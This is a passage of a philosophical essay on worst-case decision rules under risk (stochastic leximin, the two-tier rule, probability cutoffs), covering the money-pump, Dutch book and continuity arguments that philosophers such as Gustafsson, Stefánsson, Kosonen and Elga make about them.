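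In the worked example, A has no chance of ending at 4, while B has a 50% chance. Mixing each evenly with C raises the chance to 50% for A and 75% for B, so the difference halves from 50 points to 25 but still favours A. Someone who follows stochastic leximin and holds the mixture of B and C therefore declines the copy with 9. If the coin toss gives them B, they swap it for A. They end up with 4 or 5, as they do when refusing a certain fee under possibility leximin, but under stochastic leximin this is the gamble they ranked highest at the start.

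Gustafsson, citing an unpublished 2020 manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk, reports that no one can money-pump a person who follows stochastic leximin into a sure loss. Backward induction helps explain why. At the last choice in a series, the person takes the option they rank highest. Independence implies that replacing one branch of a plan with a better branch makes the whole plan better. Repeating this step back to the first choice leads them to a plan they rank at least as high as any other available plan, including declining every offer. They would therefore never choose a plan that leaves them with a worse version of what they could have kept.

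Another way to see it is that, in any one finite set of lotteries, stochastic leximin gives the same ranking as expected utility with a steep enough utility function. For the four lotteries above, the following utilities are sufficient:

| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −100,000 | −100 | −10 | −1 | 0 |

Safe then has an expected utility of −100, Steady about −1,001, Mixed about −1,003 and Bold −5,000, which matches the ranking under stochastic leximin. An exploiter can't pump someone who maximizes expected utility, so they can't pump someone who makes all the same choices either. The two rankings would differ if Steady's risk of catastrophe were small enough, because stochastic leximin violates Continuity.

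#### What the immunity costs

Stochastic leximin achieves this by ignoring how much better one outcome is than another. It ranks Steady above Mixed because Mixed could end at 40. Steady would still rank higher if that 40 became 49.99 and the 100 became a million, because Mixed would have a 29% chance of ending just below 50. The risk of catastrophe is 1% either way, so avoiding catastrophe is no reason to give up a 70% chance of a million for an extra 0.01.

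Easwaran objects to leximin on these grounds and counts how many of the seven axioms behind Buchak's theory each worst-case rule violates. By this count, Easwaran's own rule violates two, leximin four and maximin six. The extra axioms that leximin violates concern the size of the differences between outcomes.

These axioms do not include Independence, which Buchak rejects. So Easwaran's rule seems the most coherent of the three by Buchak's standards, and stochastic leximin by those of expected utility theory. Anyone convinced by Buchak's case against Independence has a reason to prefer Easwaran's rule, but they still need an answer to the money pump.

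### The two-tier rule and limits on risk

The two-tier rule keeps the advantage of stochastic leximin without ignoring the size of gains. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out the rule's mathematics, partly with AI safety in mind. It starts with a theorem Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If someone's preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but not Continuity, each outcome needs a list of utilities rather than a single one. The chooser compares options by the expected value of the first entry, then the second if the first is tied, and so on.

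They also add an axiom called *Safety First*, which says that any chance, however small, of one particular unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every gamble with no chance of it. If Continuity still holds among safe gambles, two entries are enough. Every safe outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility), and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The expected first entry is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, so the chooser minimizes that probability and uses expected utility to break ties. The two-tier rule is the special case in which utility equals value.

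Both entries are probability-weighted averages, so mixing with a third gamble scales the differences evenly, as with stochastic leximin, and Independence holds. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about sequential decisions, taking the best action at each step leads to the best overall plan from every starting point. There is therefore no gap between the plan and the later choices for an exploiter to profit from.

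Many people would rather limit the probability of catastrophe and maximize expected value within that limit than minimize the probability regardless of what else is lost. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that this more moderate-sounding rule violates Independence as well as Continuity. Under it, the best policy may require choosing at random, and which policy is best may depend on the starting point.

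A 1% limit on the risk of getting 0 is enough for a money pump. Someone with this limit prefers a sure 50 to a gamble with a 98% chance of 100 and a 2% chance of 0, because the gamble is too risky. Suppose a coin toss gives them either the gamble or a sure 50. The overall risk of getting 0 is 1%, which is acceptable, and the expected value is 74, so they prefer the toss to a sure 50.

An exploiter offers to replace the toss with a copy that pays 1 less in every outcome. The chooser foresees that if they decline and the toss gives them the gamble, its 2% risk will exceed the limit and they will swap it for the sure 50 they are then offered. Declining would therefore leave them with 50 whatever happens, while accepting gives them an expected value of 73 with a 1% risk. They accept, although declining both offers would have given them an expected value of 74 with the same risk.

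The fee in this pump can be certain, unlike the fee in the pump against possibility leximin. The chooser can avoid the fee by applying the limit once, to the whole plan, and sticking to that plan, but this is resolute choice. A limit on risk requires much smaller sacrifices than the two-tier rule but is easier to pump.

Shakerinava and colleagues' theorem describes how someone with strict priorities can choose consistently. It does not establish whether preventing catastrophe deserves such a priority, so it is not a reason to adopt the two-tier rule. The researchers say that strict priorities suit only cases where one goal can't be traded off against another, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

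### Checking how a rule uses probabilities

We can test whether and how a worst-case rule uses probabilities by taking two options it ranks differently, mixing each with an even chance of the same bad outcome, and ranking the mixtures. The rule satisfies Independence if the ranking stays the same for every such pair, whatever outcome we mix in and in whatever proportion. If a preference becomes a tie, the rule ignores improvements that have no downside. If a preference reverses, an exploiter can design a money pump.

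An argument fails this check if its proponent defends one rule by citing the coherence of another. For example, the immunity of stochastic leximin and the two-tier rule to money pumps does not extend to possibility leximin. A common sign of this mistake is a switch between "choose the option with the least bad worst case" and "make the worst case as unlikely as possible" within the same argument. In the four lotteries, possibility leximin ranks Bold second, while stochastic leximin ranks it last.

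## Paying any price to remove a tiny chance of catastrophe

Stochastic leximin and the two-tier rule protect their followers from the money pumps that work on other worst-case rules, but both violate Continuity. Someone who follows either rule will sacrifice almost anything to remove even the smallest risk of catastrophe.

### Candy bars and sudden death

The person in Gustafsson's example who won't accept any chance of sudden death for a chance at a second candy bar has preferences of this kind. If someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, continuity requires them to prefer a gamble between X and Z to a sure Y when the chance of X is high enough, and to prefer the sure Y when that chance is low enough. The candy-bar preferences violate the first requirement, because no chance of two bars short of certainty is high enough. Someone who would risk everything for any chance of utopia, however small,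 violates the second.

If death counts as the catastrophe, the two-tier rule produces the candy-bar preferences, because a sure candy bar carries no risk of death and the gamble carries some. Stochastic leximin produces the same preferences, but it also violates Continuity when no outcome is catastrophic. For example, given a choice between one candy bar for certain and a gamble that pays two bars or none, the two-tier rule compares expected values and favors the gamble if the chance of two bars is above one half. Stochastic leximin favors the certain bar even if the chance of two bars is 999,999 in a million, because the gamble could leave the person with none. Anyone who wants to give absolute priority only to avoiding catastrophe therefore needs the two-tier rule.

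Both rules also require sacrifices to reduce risks that no one can remove entirely. Suppose one policy has a 1% risk of ending at 0 and otherwise yields 100. A second policy lowers that risk by one in a billion but otherwise yields only 1. Both rules choose the second policy.

### The Lexi-Pessimist Pump

Gustafsson argues that such preferences are irrational, using a scheme he calls the Lexi-Pessimist Pump. We can apply it to the recurring gamble, in which the chance of ending at 0 has fallen to one in a billion and the chooser otherwise ends up with 100. An exploiter offers to replace the gamble with a sure 100, for a fee.

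Someone who goes by expected value will pay at most 0.0000001. Someone who follows stochastic leximin or the two-tier rule will pay any fee short of 100. If the exploiter charges 50, a follower of either rule will pay it, and would still pay it if the risk were one in a quadrillion. The exploiter is in effect selling absurdly overpriced insurance. If a billion such people each bought cover against a separate one-in-a-billion risk, the exploiter would collect 50 billion and could expect to pay one claim of 100.

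A safety measure that sacrifices half the value of the future to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction offers the same exchange as this insurance, even though no one could insure a civilization this way. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that resolute choice, or sticking to a plan, is no defence against this pump, because the pump consists of a single decision.

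Gustafsson concedes that this is not quite a money-pump argument, because in one case in a billion the fee saves the chooser from ending at 0. The argument therefore needs a further principle, which Gustafsson calls *Limit Unexploitability*. Roughly, it forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability. Gustafsson allows that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps, but still finds it compelling.

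The second, more important concession is that giving up 50 for a minute reduction in risk is not clearly irrational for someone who prefers 100 to 0 by an infinite amount. Gustafsson replies that such a person should be willing to give up any finite amount for it, which seems fanatical, but he adds in a note that an infinite difference may justify the fanaticism. He concludes that the argument is compelling for people whose preferences contain no rationally permissible infinite differences.

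So the argument has little force against a convinced lexical chooser. Applied to this gamble, the principle implies that for any fixed fee, some risk of catastrophe is too small to be worth the fee to remove. Lexical choosers reject Continuity, which implies much the same thing, and those who reject it because nothing can make up for a chance of catastrophe will reject the principle for the same reason.

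The pump is more useful for finding out who holds the lexical view. Many people who say that no gain could justify risking extinction are thinking of a risk of 1% or perhaps one in a thousand. If they are unwilling to pay 50 to remove a risk of one in a quadrillion, their preference is very strong but not absolute.

The charge of fanaticism also applies to some people who maximize expected utility. Kosonen discusses *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for a little money. If utility has no upper limit, the stranger can keep raising the promised reward until paying has the higher expected utility, however unlikely the story is. For any fixed reward, though, someone who maximizes expected utility will stop paying once the story is unlikely enough, while a lexical chooser will keep paying however unlikely it becomes.

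### Small steps down to the worst outcome

A better argument against lexical priority would start from a premise the lexical chooser accepts, and Stefánsson (2021) gives such an argument in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*. Earlier philosophers derived Continuity from weaker assumptions and Independence, which Stefánsson rejects on other grounds. His derivation doesn't use Independence, so it also applies to people who, like Buchak, reject that axiom.

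Imagine a list of possible outcomes from worst to best, each only slightly better than the one before. They might be levels of lifetime income or of a society's welfare. Stefánsson makes three assumptions about the chooser:

- Any outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between its two neighbours on the list.
- If the worse outcome in a gamble drops by one place, a higher chance of the better outcome can make up for it.
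- If A is exactly as good as B, and B exactly as good as C, then A is exactly as good as C.

Each assumption looks harmless when neighbouring outcomes hardly differ, but together they imply that any outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the next better outcome and the worst one.

We can follow the steps with ten equally spaced outcomes, numbered from 1 (the worst) to 10, and a chooser who is neutral about risk. A sure 9 is as good as an even chance of 8 or 10. If the 8 becomes a 7, the chance of 10 must rise to two thirds, and so on down the list:

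| Worse outcome in the gamble | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 10 that makes the gamble as good as a sure 9 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 6/7 | 7/8 | 8/9 |

At the end, the chooser would swap the second-best outcome for an 8/9 chance of the best and a 1/9 chance of the worst. With a thousand outcomes instead of ten, the acceptable risk of the worst falls to about one in a thousand. A more cautious person would accept less risk at every step, but the acceptable risk would never reach zero. A similar assumption about improving the better outcome in a gamble yields the full Continuity axiom.

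The lexical chooser must refuse one of these steps. A follower of stochastic leximin refuses the first, since they won't give up a sure 9 for any gamble that could end at 8. A defender of the two-tier rule is in a more awkward position. If only outcome 1 counts as catastrophic, they agree that a sure 9 is as good as a 7/8 chance of 10 and a 1/8 chance of 2. But they won't accept any chance of 1, however small, in place of that 1/8 chance of 2, although 1 is only one place lower.

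#### Stopping at a threshold

Stefánsson shows how to stop the chain without contradiction. Suppose a threshold separates catastrophic outcomes from the rest, and the first two assumptions apply only when every outcome involved is above it. The trade-offs then stop at the threshold.

Stefánsson also describes a less extreme position, on which a chooser may risk catastrophe if the possible improvement is large enough. In his example with ten outcomes, the improvement must be at least seven places. Someone at 3 would accept some risk of catastrophe for a chance of 10, but someone at 4 would not, because the best outcome is only six places higher. This fits the common thought that a civilization in a desperate state may gamble but one that is doing well should not. The two-tier rule forbids the gamble in both cases, as long as the desperate state is not itself a catastrophe. Stefánsson says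 he finds such a complete ban too extreme.

Anyone who accepts Independence cannot hold the less extreme position. By the first assumption, 4 is as good as some gamble between 5 and 3, and 3 is as good as some gamble between 10 and catastrophe. Independence lets us replace the 3 with that second gamble, so a sure 4 is as good as a gamble with some risk of catastrophe. But someone at 4 was supposed to refuse every such risk. So this chooser, like the one who put a 1% limit on risk, must give up Independence and with it the two-tier rule's protection from money pumps.

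#### Picking up £5

People will cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, which seems to count against any absolute ban on taking such risks. Stefánsson considers the same example with a £5 note and replies, on behalf of the lexical chooser, that people taking these risks doesn't show that refusing them would be irrational, and that the pedestrian may never have thought about the danger.

Both replies are fair, but at most they show that a person may refuse to cross the road for £5. A defender of a worst-case rule for civilization usually wants to claim that everyone ought to refuse the comparable risk, including the many people who would knowingly go back for the money.

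The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *maxipok* rule raises the same issue at the largest scale. The rule is to maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, which is also the first tier of the two-tier rule. Stefánsson imagines a social planner who can have a fantastic future for certain, or risk catastrophe for the same future plus one extra minute of happy life for one person. Refusing any such risk seems sensible, largely because the extra minute is trivial. But taken literally, maxipok also forbids the gamble when the extra benefit is enormous and the risk is one in a quadrillion.

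### Is catastrophe a matter of degree?

Anyone who sets the threshold at one place on the list needs a reason not to set it higher or lower. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson examines this problem for the two-tier rule, which several philosophers have proposed as a precise version of the precautionary principle.

His example is a government deciding whether to lock down an economy during an epidemic. Suppose it considers 10,000 patients in intensive care a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that there would be at most 9,999 without a lockdown, and the government is about to conclude that the economic gain from staying open justifies the harm. Then a maverick whom everyone trusts least predicts 10,000. Because there is some chance that he is right, no economic gain, however large, could now justify staying open under the two-tier rule,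 even though his forecast is only one patient above the other experts' maximum.

Stefánsson argues that making the threshold vague does not help, because the chooser may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or may find that no option is permissible.

Stefánsson grants that extinction may be an exception. Humanity either dies out or it doesn't, and almost dying out may differ in kind from dying out. This is the best case for the two-tier rule, since the threshold would mark a real boundary. But he notes that what matters about extinction may be how many people ever live, which is a matter of degree. The boundary is also less clear for other existential catastrophes. Bostrom's definition includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential as well as extinction, and destruction can be more or less drastic. Someone who gives lexical priority to avoiding all such outcomes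 has to decide how much lost potential counts, and then treat a future that loses just that much as incomparably worse than one that loses slightly less.

The two-tier rule also has a practical defence that doesn't depend on where value really divides. Its defenders argue that when nobody can estimate the probabilities and stakes well enough to calculate an expected utility, a simple rule that puts catastrophe first may give better results than a calculation with made-up numbers. Stefánsson accepts that using the rule for this reason may often be reasonable. But that defence makes the rule an approximation, to be abandoned wherever it goes badly wrong, and it plausibly does so when it requires giving up half the future over a one-in-a-billion risk. It is also hard to see how people with no usable estimates could know that one option is riskier than another by one in a billion.

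### Lee-Stronach's defence

Critics of lexical priority say it permits too much, forbids too much or leads to contradictions when choices are combined. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories with lexical priorities may become absurdly demanding once risk is involved, may permit each of two acts while forbidding doing both, or may become irrelevant to decisions. They would presumably be irrelevant if the priority applied only when disaster was certain.

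The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach answered the critics in a 2018 paper, "Moral priorities under risk". Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, adopts its main ideas and illustrates them with medical examples.

The charge of permitting too much arises if we express lexical priority by calling death infinitely bad. Smith describes a doctor with three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but carry a 20%, 1% and one in 100 million risk of a fatal reaction. Multiplying an infinite loss by any of these probabilities gives an infinite loss, so the three medicines are equally bad and the doctor may use any of them. Lee-Stronach solves this by measuring deaths and lesser harms on separate scales and comparing deaths first, as the two-tier rule does. The expected number of deaths is then 0.2, 0.01 or 0.00000001, so the doctor must use the third medicine.

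This solution can also avoid the infinite differences in Gustafsson's concession. Smith suggests that headaches may matter morally only once someone has taken appropriate precautions against death, so a death need not be infinitely worse than a headache. The lexical chooser then has a different reason to pay the exploiter's fee, but still pays the same amount.

The objection that separate scales forbid too much is harder to answer. Suppose a friend has a headache, and a short drive to the pharmacy for painkillers has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone. Separate scales forbid the drive, because any chance of death outranks any number of headaches. Lee-Stronach responds by leaving very unlikely outcomes out of the decision altogether. A cutoff of one in 50 million excludes the risk of the drive, so the friend gets the painkillers. The cutoff can depend on the moral stakes and on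 the chooser's time and resources. Smith prefers to keep small risks in the description of the choice and ignore them only in the calculation, so that a risk can count again if new evidence makes it more likely.

A strict two-tier rule avoids the charge of contradiction because it forbids any risky act whenever a safer option exists. It therefore never permits two risky acts separately while forbidding them together. The charge becomes serious only when a cutoff allows small risks, so Lee-Stronach's answer to the second charge, which adds such a cutoff, makes the view vulnerable to this third one.

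### Ignoring small risks

Suppose the two-tier rule ignores any risk of catastrophe below one in a million. The exploiter can no longer charge 50 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. But consider what the chooser would pay to remove risks on either side of the cutoff in the recurring gamble:

| Risk of ending at 0 | Most that expected value gives up | Most that the two-tier rule with a cutoff gives up |
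|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in a million | 0.00009 | Nothing |
| 1.1 in a million | 0.00011 | Anything short of 100 |

The chooser now ignores one risk and will give up almost anything to remove another that is barely larger. Kosonen finds the same pattern in versions of expected utility theory that ignore small probabilities. These versions still violate Continuity, and anyone who follows them will pay a substantial fee for a minute change in probability that crosses the cutoff.

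#### A hundred small risks

Small risks also add up. Suppose each of 100 acts has an independent chance of one in two million of causing catastrophe, half the cutoff. The rule ignores the risk every time, but the combined risk is about 50 in a million, fifty times the cutoff. If someone proposed all 100 acts as a single package, the rule would forbid it whatever the benefits. This is Huemer's paradox on a larger scale, and it gets worse with more acts:

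| Number of acts | Combined risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005% |
| 100 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% |

A civilization usually carries out a large project through many smaller decisions, and it could approve each of them while the total risk grew far beyond what it would accept in a single vote. This weakens a reply that a defender might make, that risk can't accumulate in a one-shot choice because the choice comes only once.

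Lee-Stronach's flexible cutoff suggests a remedy. Someone who expects to perform 100 risky acts could divide the cutoff by 100, or apply the original cutoff to the total risk. But it is unclear which risks the total should include. If it includes every source of catastrophe, a civilization that already faces more than a one-in-a-million risk from asteroids, pandemics and war has passed the cutoff before doing anything. No added risk is then small enough to ignore, and the rule again requires any sacrifice to avoid it. If the total includes only the risk that the present choice adds, people can get around the cutoff by splitting the choice into smaller ones.

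#### The return of the money pump

The cutoff also makes the two-tier rule vulnerable to money pumps, for the same reason that a 1% limit on risk is. Suppose a coin toss gives either 50 or a gamble whose risk is just above the cutoff. The toss carries only half the gamble's risk, which is below the cutoff, so the chooser ignores it and prefers the toss to a sure 50, although they would refuse the gamble itself.

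Kosonen considers this kind of pump more worrying than the one for Continuity, because the victim gets nothing in return for the fee. She argues that it greatly undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

A cutoff can also make the chooser indifferent to extra safety that has no downside. If two policies are identical except that one adds a one-in-two-million risk of extinction, the rule ranks them equally. The chooser could use ignored risks to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this kind of repair brings back a violation of Continuity.

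#### Dividing up the outcomes

Which outcomes we ignore under a probability cutoff can depend on how we describe them. Smith imagines a pile of painkillers in which one pill, indistinguishable from the others, is poisoned. If there are 100 million pills and the cutoff is one in 50 million, we ignore the chance of handing a friend the poisoned one. But the chance of handing over any particular pill is equally small, so if we list the outcomes pill by pill, we have to ignore all of them and have nothing left to base a decision on. Smith warns that cutoffs could make the whole framework collapse.

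A more alarming example is a policy that is certain to kill one person out of two million, chosen at random. If we list the outcomes by who dies, each has a probability of one in two million, so a rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million ignores them all. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that any such cutoff either ignores risks that no one should ignore, including the certainty that someone will die, or is unusable by people with ordinary limits on their reasoning and information.

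Extinction is less vulnerable to this trick, because we can treat every way of dying out as the same outcome. But the chooser then has to estimate the total probability of all those ways, including ones nobody has thought of, accurately enough to tell whether it is above or below one in a million.

Smith's remedy is to ignore abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. Handing over the poisoned pill would be no more abnormal than handing over any other, so that risk counts. A fatal crash on a short drive presumably involves something going wrong that needs explaining, so the driver may ignore it. This rule may work for everyday decisions like these, but it is dangerous when applied to extinction. The destruction of a civilization would be about as abnormal as any event could be, and ignoring it for that reason would defeat the purpose of putting catastrophe first.

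### A sacrifice too large to make

Someone who gives avoiding catastrophe lexical priority would make any sacrifice, however large, to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion. Readers who can name a sacrifice they would refuse to make for that reduction do not accept lexical priority.

Anyone who can name something they would refuse to give up to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe has put a limit on how bad catastrophe is. Suppose a reader would refuse to give up 10 of the 100 units, and each unit given up lowers utility by one. Catastrophe can then be at most 10 billion units of utility worse than keeping the 100, since one billionth of 10 billion is 10. A reader who thinks catastrophe is that bad is still extremely cautious, and would give up 99 of the 100 units to remove any risk above about one in 100 million. Expected utility theory permits this without a worst-case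 rule.

A defender who calls the priority absolute often responds to the one-in-a-billion case by adding that the risk must be realistic or significant. That qualification turns the rule into either a cutoff, which is open to the problem of the hundred small risks, or a very large but finite weight on catastrophe, which is no longer lexical priority.

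## Whether money pumps and Dutch books matter to someone who chooses only once

Money pumps work against possibility leximin, Easwaran's rule and limits on risk, but each pump involves a series of offers. A defender of worst-case rules can therefore reply to critics that if the long-run argument for expected value doesn't apply to a choice made only once, neither does an argument about a series of trades that will never happen.

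This *symmetry challenge* matters only to people whose rule violates Independence. It doesn't help anyone who violates Continuity against the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, because the overpriced insurance in that pump is a single purchase. People who follow stochastic leximin or the two-tier rule don't need it against the other pumps, because those pumps don't work on them.

### A pump that runs once

The challenge works best against the oldest pump, from 1955. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original offer back and has lost $60, and the dean can start again.

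A candidate who knows which swaps are coming can escape by taking the first and refusing the second. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), by Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz, removes this escape. The dean now begins by asking for a small fee to let the candidate keep the full professorship without further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post.

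The candidate reasons backwards. They would accept the last offer, so refusing the second would make them an assistant professor. They prefer the associate post to that, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing to pay would therefore leave them with the associate post. They prefer the full professorship minus a small fee, so they pay and the dean leaves.

This candidate makes only one choice. The pump against possibility leximin has the same form, since the chooser accepts a worse copy at the first offer and then has nothing left to decide. The long-run argument needs many gambles because it relies on good and bad luck evening out, but a pump needs only two or three possible choices, all known in advance, and the exploiter risks nothing.

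The money pump against a 1% limit on risk doesn't need an exploiter. First, the agent is offered the option of paying a fee to give up a later chance to switch to something safe. The second offer is that chance. A government could face both offers if a project had a scheduled review that the government could pay to cancel.

A money pump needs at least two points at which the person could choose, so nobody can pump someone who presses one button and never decides anything again. Gustafsson replies that there is no "rational luck". He argues that preferences that would force a person to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, including those where no exploiter appears. He doesn't claim that such preferences are likely to do harm.

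I don't think a defender of expected value can rescue the long-run argument in the same way, by pointing out that a cautious person *might* have faced a thousand gambles.

Ross showed that a cautious person can refuse one gamble and accept a long series of them without contradiction, so imagining the series doesn't reveal any conflict in their preferences. But someone who follows possibility leximin does have a conflict, because the same preferences that rank one plan highest at the start later lead them to abandon it.

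The principle that there is no rational luck is open to dispute, however. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz questions whether an exploitable chooser must be irrational. The pumps also assume that the chooser's preferences stay the same. Gustafsson contrasts them with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people with different aims each choose rationally and both end up worse off than they could have been. Similarly, successive governments with different aims could waste money without any of them being irrational.

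### Whether the exploiter is only there for drama

Another reply to the symmetry challenge is that the trades only illustrate a fault already in the preferences. The philosopher David Lewis took this view of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. He observed that swindlers are few and that one can always refuse to deal with them. The victim's fault, in his view, is holding two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

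Gustafsson defended a similar view of money pumps in a 2013 paper, which Levy (2014) explains and criticizes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. Suppose the dean puts all three contracts on the desk and lets the candidate take one. Whichever contract the candidate takes, they prefer one of the others. They choose only once and pay no fee, yet something still seems wrong with their preferences.

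Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, replies that a single choice can't show that someone's preferences are cyclic. If the candidate takes the associate post, that shows that they like it best, and nothing shows that they prefer another. This objection assumes that choices reveal preferences, so it has less force against Gustafsson's later book, which treats a preference as a disposition to rank options in a certain way when comparing them.

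Levy's objection doesn't need that assumption. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome about Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would seem cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome. Levy argues that preferences between pairs of options need not settle what someone prefers among all three, even for people who lack Maurice's reasons. So if no one is there to exploit cyclic preferences, it still has to be shown that something is wrong with them.

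In the 2022 book, Gustafsson no longer holds that ending up with something less preferred is enough to show irrationality, because sensible people can't always avoid it. Someone who will be given any whole number of dollars they name, for example, will always have passed up a larger amount. But they can still avoid paying for what they could have kept for free, so he now treats exploitability as the sign of irrationality.

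The 2013 argument wouldn't work against possibility leximin anyway. The rule ranks any finite set of gambles without cycles, so in a single choice there is always a gamble that no other beats. Its critics object instead to a pair of preferences. In the earlier example, A is 5 for certain, B is a coin toss between 4 and 10, and C is 4 for certain. The chooser prefers A to B, but also prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C.

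A critic could say these opinions about the same swap contradict each other, since exchanging B for A makes a difference only if the toss selects B. A defender could answer that before the toss, the chance of getting C already makes 4 the worst possible outcome, so B's chance of 4 makes the worst case worse only once the toss has ruled out C. They disagree about Independence itself.

For someone who really has only one choice, the money pump therefore adds little to the direct case for Independence. But the symmetry challenge doesn't apply to the direct case, because decisions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework are already one-off, as a commenter notes in the forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*.

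### What a Dutch book shows

Money pump arguments concern preferences, while the standard Dutch book argument concerns degrees of belief. According to Rabinowicz, both describe someone who acts to their own guaranteed disadvantage, even though the bookie knows no more than they do.

Suppose someone is 40% confident that a red horse will win a race and 40% confident that a blue horse will, but only 60% confident that one of the two will win. They regard $0.40 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if red wins, and the same for blue. They also regard $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if either wins. A bookie sells them the first two tickets and buys the third from them:

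| | Red wins | Blue wins | Another horse wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for the two tickets | −$0.80 | −$0.80 | −$0.80 |
| Received for the third ticket | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Winnings on the two tickets | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Payout on the third ticket | −$1 | −$1 | $0 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero by this person's own probabilities, but taking all three guarantees a loss of $0.20. Their confidence that one of the two horses will win should have been 80%. The bookie can offer all three bets at once, so choosing only once does not protect them.

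Dutch book arguments are meant to show that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The inference from guaranteed betting losses to constraints on rational belief is controversial, and Christensen (1996) examines it. Even if the inference succeeds, it doesn't determine how to rank outcomes, because someone whose degrees of belief obey those laws can follow expected value, stochastic leximin or the two-tier rule.

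The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the argument also assumes people's confidence determines which bets they find fair. But someone who follows maximin won't pay even a cent for a ticket that might pay nothing, however confident they are of winning. They refuse all three of the bookie's bets and lose nothing. So a Dutch book doesn't directly refute a worst-case rule, although it may show that a particular follower of the rule has muddled beliefs.

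### Two bets that guarantee a gain

If worst-case choosers are too cautious to fall for a sure loss, perhaps they will miss a sure gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a pair of bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

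Someone offers Bet A and then immediately Bet B. The chooser knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing about H between them. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person will accept at least one of the bets, since refusing both is certain to turn out worse than accepting both.

Anyone who maximizes expected value with a single probability for H passes this test. Bet A has a positive expected value if that probability is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. Elga argues against the view that evidence can be too vague to support a single probability. Suppose the chance of rain could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and the chooser follows maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their lowest expected value. That value is −$5 for Bet A (at 80%) and −$7.50 for Bet B (at 10%). A short-sighted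 chooser, who considers each bet in isolation, refuses both and forgoes a sure $5. A short-sighted follower of maximin does the same, because each bet could lose $10.

The result changes if the chooser foresees Bet B when deciding on Bet A. After accepting Bet A, they would also accept Bet B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. After refusing Bet A, they would refuse Bet B too and end up with nothing. The first decision is therefore between $5 and $0, so they accept both bets. Elga overlooked this in the original paper and concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the rule escapes the argument. In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) also finds an acceptable rule that handles the two bets correctly, then offers a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

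The rule still has a drawback. As Elga notes, people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose the same chooser can bet on a fair coin, winning $12 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The bet's expected value is $1, so they want it. Before they decide, someone who knows both the result of the toss and tomorrow's weather offers to tell them whether the two "match", meaning heads and rain, or tails and no rain.

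If the answer is yes, the chance of heads becomes the same as the chance of rain, which could be as low as 10%. If the answer is no, it becomes the same as the chance of a dry day, which could be as low as 20%. The bet's lowest expected value is negative in both cases, so the chooser would refuse it. Hearing the answer leaves them with $0 instead of a bet worth $1, so they would pay almost $1 not to hear it.

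Elga's bets don't show that it is irrational to refuse a single gamble because of its worst outcome. Someone who is offered only Bet A and refuses it has passed up a gamble that could have lost them $10, not a sure gain. *Combining Bets* (2008), a blog post with an equivalent pair of bets, grants that it can be permissible to refuse either bet alone but not both together, and asks what happens if the chooser doesn't know that both are coming.

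### Sticking to a plan

Foresight is enough to handle Elga's bets, but it leads the chooser to pay in the pump against possibility leximin. Resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan, blocks that pump. The chooser starts with the mixture of B and C and plans to decline both offers. If the toss gives them B, they keep it, even though they would now prefer A. They end up with 4 or 10, as they wanted, and pay nothing.

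Resolute choosers reject *separability*, the assumption behind the pumps that only what can still happen matters. One reason to take them seriously is Edward McClennen's argument, reported by Zhao, that every approach to a series of choices has some drawback. Short-sighted choosers change their plans midway. Choosers who use backward induction may end up with a plan they would not have picked if they could have settled everything at the start. Resolute choosers avoid both problems, but only by giving up separability.

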